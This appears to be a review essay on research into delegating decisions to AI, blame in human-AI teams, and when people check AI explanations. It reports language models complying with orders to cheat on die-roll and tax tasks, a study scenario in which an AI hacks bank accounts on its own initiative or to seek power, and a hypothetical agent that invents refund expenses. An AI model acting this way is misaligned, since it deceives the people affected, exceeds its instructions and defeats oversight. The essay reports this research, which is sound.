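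### Convenient beliefs about the AI

Hüholt proposes that people who want to avoid the decision persuade themselves to delegate it. Because they don't know how good the AI is, they can believe it is good enough. Economists call this kind of uncertainty "moral wiggle room": it lets people act in their own interest, here by avoiding an uncomfortable choice, and still think well of themselves.

To test this, participants in every group rated whether an AI could choose between the donations better than they could, make a high-quality decision of this kind, and make good moral decisions in general. Hüholt argues that if motives did not affect these beliefs, they should not depend on whether the donation was real.

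Among people who could delegate to the AI, the average rating was 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among people who could delegate only to a person, the average was 2.47 in both cases. Unlike the responsibility ratings, these averages cover whole groups that Hüholt formed at random, so existing differences between people probably don't explain the gap. The situation itself seems to have changed what people said about AI.

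However, the difference was only 0.18 points, about a sixth of a standard deviation, and every group's average stayed below the midpoint of the scale. People who delegated to the AI rated it much higher than those who turned it down (about 3.5 versus 2.4), but they may have thought highly of AI before the study began.

Participants also gave these ratings after deciding whether to delegate, so some may have raised their opinion of the AI to make their choice seem reasonable. This would still be self-serving, but it would not explain why they delegated.

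The same pattern of ratings could also arise without self-deception. When researchers let an AI allocate real donations, participants may reasonably infer that the researchers think it is competent. A hypothetical AI gives them less reason to think so, and people offered only a human delegate have no such evidence.

Another set of ratings gives mixed evidence. When the donation was real, people who were offered an AI rated it slightly more capable of feelings such as compassion and guilt (1.83 compared with 1.70). The researchers' confidence in an AI gives little reason to think it feels guilt, so this result fits Hüholt's explanation better. But ratings of the AI's ability to plan and think ahead did not change, although these abilities would seem just as useful to someone looking for an excuse to delegate.

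An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by telling participants exactly how the AI works and how often people agree with its choices. If participants are exploiting uncertainty, real stakes should affect their beliefs less once they have this information.

### Instructions that leave the intention vague

People can also avoid responsibility through how they instruct a machine. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a task that psychologists often use to measure cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60.

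In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report them. The researchers varied how participants instructed the machine.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the machine: honest, partly dishonest or always six | About 50% |
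| Goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat with rules, participants had to write something like "if the roll is 1, report 6". With the dial, they could ask for more profit without specifying any false reports. The program then set a target total between 35 and 60 and changed reports at random until the total reached the target. Köbis and colleagues conclude that people cheat more when they can get a machine to cheat for them without explicitly telling it to.

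The 15% figure needs careful interpretation because only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest. Someone who randomly set the dial would have had a 14% chance of being counted as honest, compared with 33% for someone who randomly picked an example set. Someone who chose a middle position may have seen it as a sensible compromise rather than a request to lie.

But participants were clearly not choosing at random. According to Neuroscience News, between a third and a half of those who were dishonest with the dial cheated as much as possible. Random choice among the six dishonest positions would have put only about a sixth of them at the most dishonest one. Köbis and colleagues found the same main results when they analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories, and when they changed the labels at the ends of the dial.

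Vagueness probably explains only part of the cheating, because honesty fell from 95% to 75% even when participants had to spell out every lie, a drop the researchers had not expected. A dial marked "maximize profit" also makes cheating look like a normal setting that somebody built on purpose, so people may have felt they had permission as well as an excuse.

In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in their own words for language models and for human agents. About 25% said they had asked for some cheating in the die-roll task, similar to the share with explicit rules. Most asked for honest reports, even though they could have been as vague as they liked. They asked for no more cheating from machines than from people. In a second task, which involved declaring income for tax, they asked machines to declare an average of 82.9% of the income, slightly less than the 85.0% they asked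 people to declare. Most people now instruct AI agents in ordinary language, so 25% is probably a better guide to their behaviour than the much higher rate of cheating with the dial.

The agents themselves differed much more. When told to cheat fully, human agents complied roughly 25% to 40% of the time across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models, which date from 2024 or earlier, complied roughly 60% to 95% of the time. Delegating to a machine may therefore remove the second check that a person's conscience provides.

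Köbis and colleagues asked participants afterwards how guilty and how responsible they felt, but found no clear way to interpret the measures of moral emotions. The evidence for a link to responsibility therefore comes from how participants behaved.

Even so, Köbis and colleagues advise designers to avoid interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret their instructions, and to always leave people the option of doing the task themselves. For example, an agent told to "get me the biggest refund you can" could ask whether the user wants to claim only expenses with receipts. The user would then have to state an intention that the original request left open.

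Vague instructions may also give people a reason to avoid reading an agent's account of its work. Someone who asked for the biggest refund can believe that the agent got it honestly until they read that it invented two expenses. Köbis and colleagues did not test whether people avoid such accounts for this reason, but Hüholt's dissertation also includes experiments on when people choose to see an AI's explanation.

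### Avoiding responsibility or saving effort

People also delegate to save work, and an experimenter cannot tell which motive someone had just from seeing that they delegated. In Hüholt's studies, delegating to an AI saved exactly as much work as delegating to a person, so saving work may explain why some people delegated, but not why they preferred the AI.

The people who delegated still seem to have cared about the donation. In the second study, 41% of those who found the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy. But a difficult choice takes more thought and is more uncomfortable to be responsible for, so this result fits both motives.

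In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman separated the motives more clearly by making delegation slow. Each participant received $10 and decided how much to share with a stranger. They could involve ChatGPT, which would carry out the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code, but this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% involved it anyway, so saving effort was very unlikely to be their motive.

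Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, and those who did gave significantly less to the stranger. Tontrup and Sprigman found that generous people were more likely to involve it, so the difference doesn't seem to come from selfish people choosing ChatGPT more often. They argue that generous people feel worse about keeping the money and so gain more from sharing the responsibility. Participants who considered the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to involve it.

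As a control, Tontrup and Sprigman replaced ChatGPT with an ordinary computer program that followed the same procedure, to isolate the effect of people seeing the AI as a responsible agent. This accounts for the distance that any intermediary puts between the giver and the stranger, but some people may just have been curious about ChatGPT, which is well known and more interesting to use than a plain program.

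Köbis and colleagues' second study suggests that the wish to avoid responsibility has limits. Its 801 participants, apart from a control group, could choose whether to delegate the die-roll reports. About half delegated, regardless of how they could give instructions. The researchers had predicted that more would delegate when the instructions could be vague, since this gave them a better excuse. Those who delegated cheated at much the same rates as in the first study. Participants seem to have used the excuse when they had it, but not to have sought it out. In the later experiments, after both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74% said they would rather do it themselves in future.

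Other experiments removed the choice to delegate, which makes cause and effect easier to separate. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018), people divided money jointly with either another person or a machine. The type of partner made no detectable difference to how responsible or guilty they felt, and little difference to what they chose. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) used participants' choices to train an algorithm and varied how much each person's choices influenced it. People chose more selfishly when they had less influence, so reducing someone's causal responsibility can change how they behave.

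If some people delegate to avoid responsibility, holding them more firmly to account might make them check the AI's work more carefully, but it might also make them hand over more of the decision. Hüholt's participants delegated to the AI slightly more often when the donation was real, and they could not check its choice afterwards. An organisation that wants its staff to take responsibility may therefore need to decide which choices they can delegate, as well as who answers for the results.

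## Who is blamed when a person and an AI get a loan decision wrong

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 participants. When a team made a bad decision, participants assigned more responsibility to a human who had worked with an AI than to one who had worked with another human. This might surprise a loan officer who expects the AI to take some of the blame, since many people distrust machines with moral decisions.

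In the first experiment, 302 participants imagined working in a bank's loan department, paired with either an AI system or a colleague. The team checked each loan request against documents such as payslips and decided how much to lend. Participants then learned that customers had complained of discrimination, and that an internal audit had found the team responsible. They divided the responsibility by moving a slider between "You" and the other team member.

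The later experiments varied the mistake and the person whose responsibility participants rated. In the second experiment, participants judged a stranger called "Employee 1". This person's team had either falsified clients' financial information, which left the clients with loans they couldn't afford, or put the wrong file numbers on applications, which made another team work overtime. In the fourth, some participants imagined themselves in the team and others judged someone called Jo. The table gives the human's average share of the responsibility, out of 100.

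| Experiment and person judged | Mistake | Share when working with an AI | Share when working with a person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Oneself | Discrimination | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2. Employee 1 | Falsified information | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2. Employee 1 | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3. Oneself | Unaffordable loans | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4. Oneself | Discrimination | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |
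| 4. Jo | Discrimination | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |

Participants gave the human a share of the blame roughly 10 points higher when the partner was an AI, and the seriousness of the mistake made no detectable difference. They did this even when judging themselves, although people usually try to protect their own reputation. The audit had faulted the two-member team and nothing in the scenario cleared these participants, so they had some reason to blame themselves, though Nyilasy and colleagues write that they had none.

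The rise is also relative to a team of two people. In the first experiment, participants gave an AI partner slightly more than half of the responsibility, and gave a human colleague even more.

Participants disagreed much more when one team member was an AI. In the version with falsified information, the standard deviation of their answers was about 23 points with an AI and 11 with a second employee. Most people seem to have split the responsibility between two humans roughly evenly, which makes sense when they don't know who made the mistake. With an AI, some may have moved the slider towards the human because they think software can't be responsible for anything, not because they thought the human had behaved worse. Separate ratings for each party would have distinguished these two reasons.

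### The AI's perceived lack of autonomy

Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI as bound by its instructions, training and safety restrictions, and see its human partner as the one who could have questioned or overruled it. They tested this in the second experiment by asking participants to divide autonomy between the two team members, again with sliders.

Participants rated the human's autonomy about 17.6 points higher when the partner was an AI. Each additional point of autonomy was associated with about 0.3 more points of responsibility. Perceived autonomy therefore accounts for roughly 5.3 points (17.6 × 0.3) of the 12.2-point rise in responsibility, or a little under half. It does not explain the other 6.8 points.

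This calculation, a *mediation analysis*, does not establish that perceived autonomy caused the rise. The researchers measured perceived autonomy but did not vary it, and they asked about it after participants had assigned responsibility. Participants who had just blamed the employee might have justified the blame by describing the employee as freer.

Two other explanations had less support. In the third experiment, participants with an AI partner did not report a greater threat to their self-worth than those with a colleague. In the fourth, participants thought the AI had less of a mind, including less ability to tell right from wrong, but this did not predict how they divided responsibility. By contrast, *It's the AI's fault, not mine* links seeing more of a mind in an AI to blaming it more.

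If perceived autonomy explains part of the rise, people should assign humans less of this extra responsibility as AI seems more autonomous. This is an inference, because Nyilasy and colleagues did not vary the AI's autonomy. By their figures, the change might also be modest. Even if all 5.3 points disappeared because people saw the AI as being as autonomous as a colleague, they would still assign the human 6.8 points more responsibility than in a human team. The researchers suggest that the effect might reverse if the AI had broad authority or if rules tightly constrained the human.

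### What happens when the AI decides more

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied the AI's autonomy. About 160 participants each read one of three stories in which an AI hacked bank accounts, then rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100.

| What happened in the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
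|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI decided to hack bank accounts | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI decided to seek power, and chose hacking as a way to get money | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants' ratings of how much each party caused the loss followed the same pattern. The rating for the user fell from 82 in the first story to 51 in the second and 48 in the third, while the rating for the AI rose from 62 to about 80 in the second and changed little in the third.

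People blamed the user less in the second story than in the first, which fits the prediction that people blame the human less when the AI decides more. But the user also went from ordering a crime to making an innocent request. Between the second and third stories, the user stayed innocent and the AI became much more autonomous, yet blame hardly changed. The user's intentions may therefore matter more than the AI's autonomy.

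In a later experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI ordered a human to hack the accounts. Participants gave the human about 87 points of blame for obeying, compared with 47 for an AI that obeyed the same order from a human. This supports Nyilasy and colleagues' view that people expect a human, but not an AI, to refuse.

*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026) found that people held a human reviewer less responsible when an AI did more of the work. The study gave 300 people a story about a legal recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating information. In one version, the AI only found and organised documents. In another, it made a recommendation that the reviewer could revise. In the third, it did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before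 confirming. On a scale from 1 to 7, the reviewer's average responsibility rating fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87 across the three versions, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76. Liu and Li point out that the reviewer also had less authority and fewer opportunities to intervene as the AI's role grew, so the AI's autonomy may not have caused the change by itself.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) asked 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a general who sends out a combat aircraft, whose pilot then bombs surrendering soldiers. The general's role stayed the same, but participants held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions" than when the pilot was an experienced human. Calling an AI autonomous was evidently not enough to remove this extra responsibility. People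 may also need to hear that the human had less control.

### Why some studies put more responsibility on the AI

*Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems* (Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso, 2025) studied how 321 participants judged decisions that a human and an AI had made together. The study varied whether participants took the perspective of the person involved or of an observer, and whether the outcome was good or bad. Overall, participants tended to hold the AI more responsible.

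This need not contradict the lending experiments, because the two studies make different comparisons. Brailsford and colleagues compared the human with the AI, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared a human who had an AI partner with one who had a human partner. People can give most of the responsibility to the AI and still give the human more than they would in a human team, as they did on average in the first lending experiment.

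An earlier study, *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), compared a driver whose AI assistant was on with one whose assistant was off. It gave 746 participants stories about an assistant that could warn a driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and asked them to rate responsibility from −100 to 100. When there was a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points lower and the AI 47 points higher if the assistant had been on, even though they described the AI as a tool.

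In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues removed AI from the story and found no such sharing of responsibility. People did not rate the tool as more responsible when it was active. They rated the driver as less responsible in that case, by 17 points on average, but the main analysis did not count this difference as reliable. The contrast between AI and ordinary technology is therefore clearer in people's judgments of the machine than in their judgments of the driver.

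Together, these results suggest that people hold an AI more responsible than an ordinary tool but less responsible than a human colleague. If so, the effect of introducing an AI depends on how people worked before. A loan officer who used to decide alone may seem less responsible once an AI helps, while one who used to share decisions with a colleague may seem more responsible if an AI replaces that colleague.

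Other differences between the studies also affect the results:

- **Observer or participant.** In the fourth lending experiment, participants gave Jo about 8 points more responsibility than they gave themselves when the partner was an AI.
- **Good or bad outcome.** Longin and colleagues' participants rated the active AI 86 points more responsible when the driver avoided a crash than when the car crashed. The lending experiments included only mistakes, so they reveal nothing about credit.
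- **Clear or ambiguous fault.** Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who’s to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 people in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that was the human or the machine. Assumptions about AI may matter most when nobody knows who made the mistake.
- **Imagined or real task.** It costs nothing to accept blame for an imaginary loan. Kirchkamp and Strobel's participants, who divided real money, felt about as responsible with a machine partner as with a human one.

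The choice of parties also affects how people assign responsibility. The lending slider had no position for the bank's management or the company that built the AI. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests, participants judged the user less harshly, even though the user in this version had also left the AI unsupervised. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. If the slider had included other humans, Nyilasy and colleagues' participants might have assigned them some of the responsibility they gave the loan officer.

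### Taking the blame with little control

Douer and Meyer are concerned about "moral crumple zones", people who take more blame than their control over a system justifies. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares them to the crumple zone of a car, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. An operator who takes the blame for a system instead protects the technology's reputation at their own expense.

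One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted.

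Newspapers blamed human error. An Associated Press article opened with the operators' mistakes and mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it hard to control. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that the newspapers' account left out the people who designed the control room, the managers who had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters, and the regulators who tolerated poor maintenance.

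*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to current AI with the example of a medical chatbot that recommends unsafe medicines. The hospital has made a nurse the "human in the loop", so people blame the nurse for failing to catch the error.

The lending experiments do not test Elish's idea directly, because participants did not learn how much control the human had. Liu and Li's study comes closer. Its participants assigned less responsibility to a reviewer who could do little, which suggests that people take limited control into account, although the average rating was still near the middle of the scale. But Liu and Li described the reviewer's limited role plainly, whereas newspaper readers in 1979 had to reach the end of the article to learn about the control room. Operators may be most likely to be blamed unfairly when the public knows who acted but not what that person could see or change.

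A loan officer who confirms hundreds of AI recommendations a day, with little practical power to change them, may feel less responsible for the results. Faas and colleagues found this with drone overseers who had only one option. But if the bank turns out to have discriminated against its customers, they will see her name on the rejections and may hold her more responsible than if she had worked with a human colleague instead of an AI.

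The mismatch also appeared with a human partner in the fourth lending experiment, where participants gave Jo about 10 points more responsibility than themselves. An AI partner raised both figures by similar amounts, so the gap stayed about the same. To see whether the gap widens when an AI takes over more of the work, researchers would need to have people oversee a working system, then ask both them and outside observers about the same mistake.

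Nyilasy and colleagues recommend that organisations document who can overrule the AI and how each decision was reached, so that perceived responsibility matches actual control. These records could protect the loan officer from unfair blame and help her see which decisions she can change. But the experiments measured only what people said about responsibility, not what they did. An employee who expects to be blamed has a reason to read the AI's explanation carefully, but she may instead focus on proving that she followed the procedure.

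## Who opens the explanation of an AI's decision

A loan officer who expects to take the blame for a decision has a reason to check the AI's explanation, but it can help her only if she opens it. Many experiments show an explanation to every participant, so researchers can't tell who would have looked for one. In Hüholt's delegation experiments, people were more willing to delegate a donation to an AI than to another person. Hüholt and three co-authors also ran two experiments in which participants could choose whether to look at the explanation.

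The analysis covered answers from 393 Americans in the first experiment and 492 in the second. Each participant read about a self-driving car that could not avoid an accident but could either stay on course or swerve. In the moral version, the car would hit one of two groups of pedestrians. In the neutral version, it would only damage property. The researchers matched the scenarios in pairs, so if the pedestrians differed in age in the moral version, for example, the objects differed in hardness in the neutral one.

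Participants first said what they would do, then saw the AI's choice and a brief, general description of how it decided. They could click to read a more detailed explanation. Clicking took no extra time because everyone waited 90 seconds either way, and nothing later in the experiment depended on whether they clicked.

| Experiment and scenario | Opened it, overall | When the AI disagreed with them | When the AI agreed with them |
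|---|---|---|---|
| First, neutral | 88% | 91% | 84% |
| First, moral | 85% | 77% | 88% |
| Second, neutral | 85% | 91% | 79% |
| Second, moral | 86% | 87% | 85% |

Most people opened the explanation in every group, and the moral and neutral versions did not differ reliably overall.

In the first experiment, people seemed to avoid the explanation when the AI disagreed with them on a moral question. But only 50 participants faced such a disagreement, because 71% agreed with the AI in the moral version, compared with 44% in the neutral one. In the second experiment, the researchers adjusted which scenarios people saw as the data came in, to keep agreement close to half in both versions, and the apparent avoidance disappeared.

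Hüholt concludes from the second experiment that people are more likely to open an explanation when the AI disagrees with them. However, the coefficient behind this conclusion applies only to the neutral scenarios, because her statistical model adjusts separately for the moral ones. In the moral scenarios, the difference was only about 2.5 percentage points. The effect of disagreement did not differ reliably between the neutral and moral scenarios, so it is unclear whether disagreement matters less in moral decisions.

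If people do open an AI's explanation less often when they agree with its decision, this could weaken oversight when the overseer has made the same mistake as the AI. Such an overseer has the most to learn from the explanation but sees little reason to open it.

### Curiosity, discomfort and defending one's own view

Before choosing whether to open the explanation, participants in the first experiment rated how anxious and how curious they felt about reading it. The moral scenarios made them more anxious, by about 0.56 points on a 4-point scale, but this added anxiety did not make them less likely to open the explanation. In the neutral version, but not the moral one, anxious participants were less likely to open it. Curious participants were more likely to open it in both versions.

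Moral dilemmas made people slightly less curious in the first experiment and made no difference on average in the second. The researchers had expected the dilemmas to make people more curious.

The second experiment also used 7-point scales to measure *accuracy motivation* (the wish to understand the situation correctly) and *defence motivation* (the wish to protect one's first judgement). The odds of opening the explanation more than tripled with each extra point of accuracy motivation. When the AI disagreed with the participant, the odds fell by a little over half with each extra point of defence motivation. A fall of that size would lower the share of people opening the explanation from 85% to about 72%. The fall was smaller when the AI agreed, but the difference between the two cases was not quite statistically reliable.

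Defence motivation was higher in the moral scenarios, at 4.9 compared with 4.5. Accuracy motivation was also slightly higher, but the difference was not reliable. Hüholt suggests that moral decisions may push people both towards opening the explanation and towards avoiding it, leaving the average unchanged.

These motives are hard to separate from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. One item measuring accuracy motivation was "I wanted to obtain the most accurate possible understanding of the situation." Agreeing with it is close to saying that one wants the explanation. An item for defence motivation asked how much participants had thought about their own original decision, which a careful reader might also do. The researchers measured both motives but varied neither, so they could not show that changing a motive would change what people open.

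The high rates still count against a simple version of the claim that people neglect explanations because they don't feel responsible. About 85% of these participants clicked, even though they had no control over the car and the accident was imaginary, so they had almost nothing to be responsible for. But opening the explanation took only a click, and each person saw only one unfamiliar decision. Hüholt expects curiosity to fade when people see similar decisions repeatedly. A click also doesn't show that someone read or checked the explanation.

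### People who prefer others to decide

When people face several decisions and have other ways to answer, they open fewer explanations. Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, asked 810 volunteers to judge whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. One of the myths was that pregnant women should eat for two. Participants imagined they were preparing a nutrition pamphlet for a children's health organisation.

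Participants could answer right away or ask to see ChatGPT's verdict. Those who asked for the verdict could then open its explanation. The researchers warned participants that the AI might be wrong, and it was wrong about four of the ten statements.

The average participant looked at the verdict for 30% of the statements and at the explanation for 23%. Dividing 23 by 30 suggests that people who had seen a verdict opened the explanation roughly three quarters of the time. This is the fairer rate to compare with Hüholt's experiments, where all participants saw the AI's decision automatically. The 23% seems far below the rates in those experiments mostly because participants often didn't look at the verdict, and they were offered the explanation only after they had.

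Mei and colleagues were mainly interested in *buckpassing*, a tendency to leave decisions to others. They measured it with a questionnaire that included items such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me", and scored it from 0 to 12. High scorers asked for the AI's verdict on 33% of statements, and low scorers on 25%. High scorers also said they had relied on the AI more.

Buckpassing did not reliably predict whether people opened explanations, but it did predict how long they spent on them. The average was 14 seconds, and people spent about 0.4 seconds less for each extra point on the buckpassing scale. A typical high scorer would therefore spend about 2.4 seconds less than a typical low scorer. People who scored higher on vigilance, the habit of gathering information thoroughly before deciding, spent longer. These times run from opening the explanation to choosing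 an answer, so they include thinking as well as reading.

This is the closest result so far to a link between avoiding responsibility and reviewing less, and counting only clicks would have missed it. However, buckpassing is self-reported and tends to go with stress and low confidence, which Mei and colleagues offer as possible explanations for their results. Someone who doubts their own knowledge may defer to an AI while still feeling fully responsible for the pamphlet. The link between buckpassing and asking for the verdict also became borderline when the researchers adjusted for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI.

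Deferring to the AI could lead participants to wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 23% of the time if they had looked at its verdict and 57% if they had not. When the AI was right, the figures were 90% and 84%. The first gap may be partly due to people asking for help with statements they found difficult.

Reading for longer might not have helped participants catch the errors. For some of the wrong verdicts, the researchers had asked ChatGPT to argue for the wrong answer and used its arguments as the explanation. Readers needed some knowledge of nutrition or another source to check such an explanation, and without either, studying it carefully could leave them more convinced of the wrong answer.

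### The effort of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023; first circulated in 2022) argues that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. If following an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people have little reason to check. The paper uses this argument to explain why people in earlier experiments accepted an AI's wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. Other researchers had attributed that result to cognitive biases or misplaced trust.

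The researchers tested this with mazes. Each maze had a starting point and four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested which one led out. It was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake. They measured *over-reliance*, the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

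They ran five studies with 731 people in total, reusing some participants' results for comparison in more than one study.

| What the researchers varied | People compared | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, and whether the AI's path was visible | 340 | The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in large mazes, with no detectable effect in small or medium ones |
| Highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right") | 340 | Less over-reliance with the highlighted path in medium and large mazes |
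| How obvious the AI's mistake was | 286 | No over-reliance among the 15 people whose path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze | 114 | Less over-reliance with the larger bonus |
| How much pay people would give up to have an explanation | 76 | They valued explanations more in medium mazes than in small ones, and highlighted paths more than written directions |

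Without explanations, people also accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones. This fits the account, because medium mazes take more work to check. In the last study, participants chose repeatedly between more pay without an explanation and less pay with one, until the researchers could estimate the pay difference at which they had no preference. Participants valued a highlighted path about 19 credits more than written directions, or roughly 2 cents more per maze.

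The researchers had expected the highlighted path to help in medium mazes too, but this prediction failed. They had also expected its effect in large mazes to depend on how much people enjoy demanding thought, but found no reliable sign of this.

A highlighted path through a maze is also an unusually good explanation, because a person can verify the answer by following it to the exit. A list of the factors behind a loan decision can show that the AI gave weight to income, but not whether the applicant will repay. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that many explanations give only a rough understanding of an AI's output, and that solving a maze has none of the consequences of a medical or legal decision.

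Their account nevertheless suggests that autonomy could reduce review without affecting users' sense of responsibility. A more autonomous agent takes more steps, so its log becomes longer and harder to follow, like written directions through a large maze. The user may feel as responsible as ever and still find that checking isn't worth the effort. The account also suggests that cognitive forcing, in which an interface makes people think before they see or accept an AI's answer, may work by making the answer take more effort to accept.

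### Later tests of the account

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, expressed a similar idea mathematically, building on earlier work by Bansal and colleagues. A person can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. A right answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and working out an answer takes effort worth λ. P_AI is the AI's chance of being right, and P_H is the person's chance if they do the work. The expected payoffs are:

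Accept: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

Solve: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

A person who wants the larger payoff should accept the AI's answer when:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose a person would be right 85% of the time and the AI 80%. If the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one add up to 10, and the effort of deciding alone is equivalent to losing 1, the person should accept the answers of any AI that is right at least 75% of the time. They should therefore accept this AI's answers, even though they would be more accurate alone. As Holstein and colleagues point out, this means people can over-rely on an AI while reasoning correctly with full information.

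One remedy is to pay people for the extra work. In an experiment, 180 people classified distorted photographs with the help of an AI. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus another 3 pence for each photograph they classified correctly without accepting the AI's answer. A third group earned 3 pence per correct answer and could earn a 6-pence bonus, but only on photographs where the AI had low confidence.

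The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved performance. The flat bonus rewarded people for ignoring the AI even where the AI was better, so some pursued the extra payment even when it made their decisions less accurate. Organisations that want staff to review more may therefore get more interventions but not better decisions if they reward every intervention equally.

*Raising the Stakes* (2025) found no significant difference in how appropriately people relied on an AI under low and high stakes, though people with more at stake tended to defer more to its wrong advice. This is hard to reconcile with the cost-benefit account, which predicts more checking when mistakes are serious. One possible reason is that people check only if they think it will get them closer to the right answer. If they doubt their own judgement, following the AI may seem safer when more is at stake.

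People's own descriptions of their behaviour fit the account better. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One said a person can keep prompting without caring what commands the AI gives, as long as the final result works. Someone who works this way still reviews the result but skips the explanation of how the AI reached it. Another participant became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

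Other people's habits may also affect whether someone checks an AI's output. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a computer simulation in which making checks easier was not enough to prevent widespread over-reliance, because people still copied others who used AI output unchecked. Making checks visible to others worked better. The simulation shows that this could happen under its assumptions, but it had not yet been fitted to records of real work.

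### When reviewing is worth it

None of these studies varied how responsible people felt. A simple inequality can show where responsibility might fit into the cost-benefit account. It is a simplification for illustration, not a model taken from any of the studies. Reviewing pays for a person when:

r × p × d × L > c

- r is the share of the loss that the person feels is theirs, from 0 to 1.
- p is the probability that the AI has made an error.
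- d is the chance that a review would catch the error in time.
- L is the loss if nobody catches it.
- c is the effort of reviewing, in the same units as the loss.

Suppose a manager approves payments that an AI agent has prepared. A wrong payment costs the firm €400. A review catches half of all errors and takes time that she values at €4.

| Felt share of the loss (r) | Error rate (p) | Expected benefit to her | Worth €4 of effort? |
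|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | €10 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 5% | €3 | No |
| 1 | 1% | €2 | No |
| 0.3 | 1% | €0.60 | No |

When the AI's error rate is 5%, whether an employee reviews its decision depends on how responsible she feels for the loss. A review would save the firm €10 on average and take €4 of her time. If she feels responsible for only 30% of the loss, the review is worth just €3 to her, so she skips it. She is complacent, although her choice is sensible from her own point of view.

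With an error rate of 1%, a review would save €2 on average but cost €4, so it isn't worth doing even if she feels the whole loss as her own. She would leave the explanations unread whether or not she felt responsible, so a record of unread explanations isn't enough to tell whether someone has stopped feeling responsible.

At the 5% error rate, she would review the explanation if she felt responsible for more than 40% of the loss, or if a clearer summary halved the effort to €2. At the 1% rate, no increase in felt responsibility could make the review worth €4 of effort. If the explanation contained nothing that could expose an error, d would be close to zero and neither change would help.

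Felt responsibility and the size of the loss appear in the inequality only as a product, r × L, which is the part of the loss that a person treats as their own. The 50-cent bonus that Vasconcelos and colleagues offered increased people's personal stake in much the same way, so its effect is indirect evidence that felt responsibility could affect checking, if feeling responsible works like having money at stake. That assumption may be wrong, because a person might check out of duty, without estimating any loss, or might feel so anxious about being responsible that they avoid looking.

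The inequality also leaves out curiosity. Hüholt's participants had no loss to prevent, so the left-hand side was zero for all of them, yet most opened the explanation. A fuller version would add the satisfaction of learning why the AI made its decision and subtract the discomfort of learning that one's view might be wrong. It would also use the error rate the person believes, which can differ greatly from the real one. The participant who found the invented article had probably learned little about how often AI makes mistakes overall, but began checking anyway.

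### When explanations shift responsibility towards the AI

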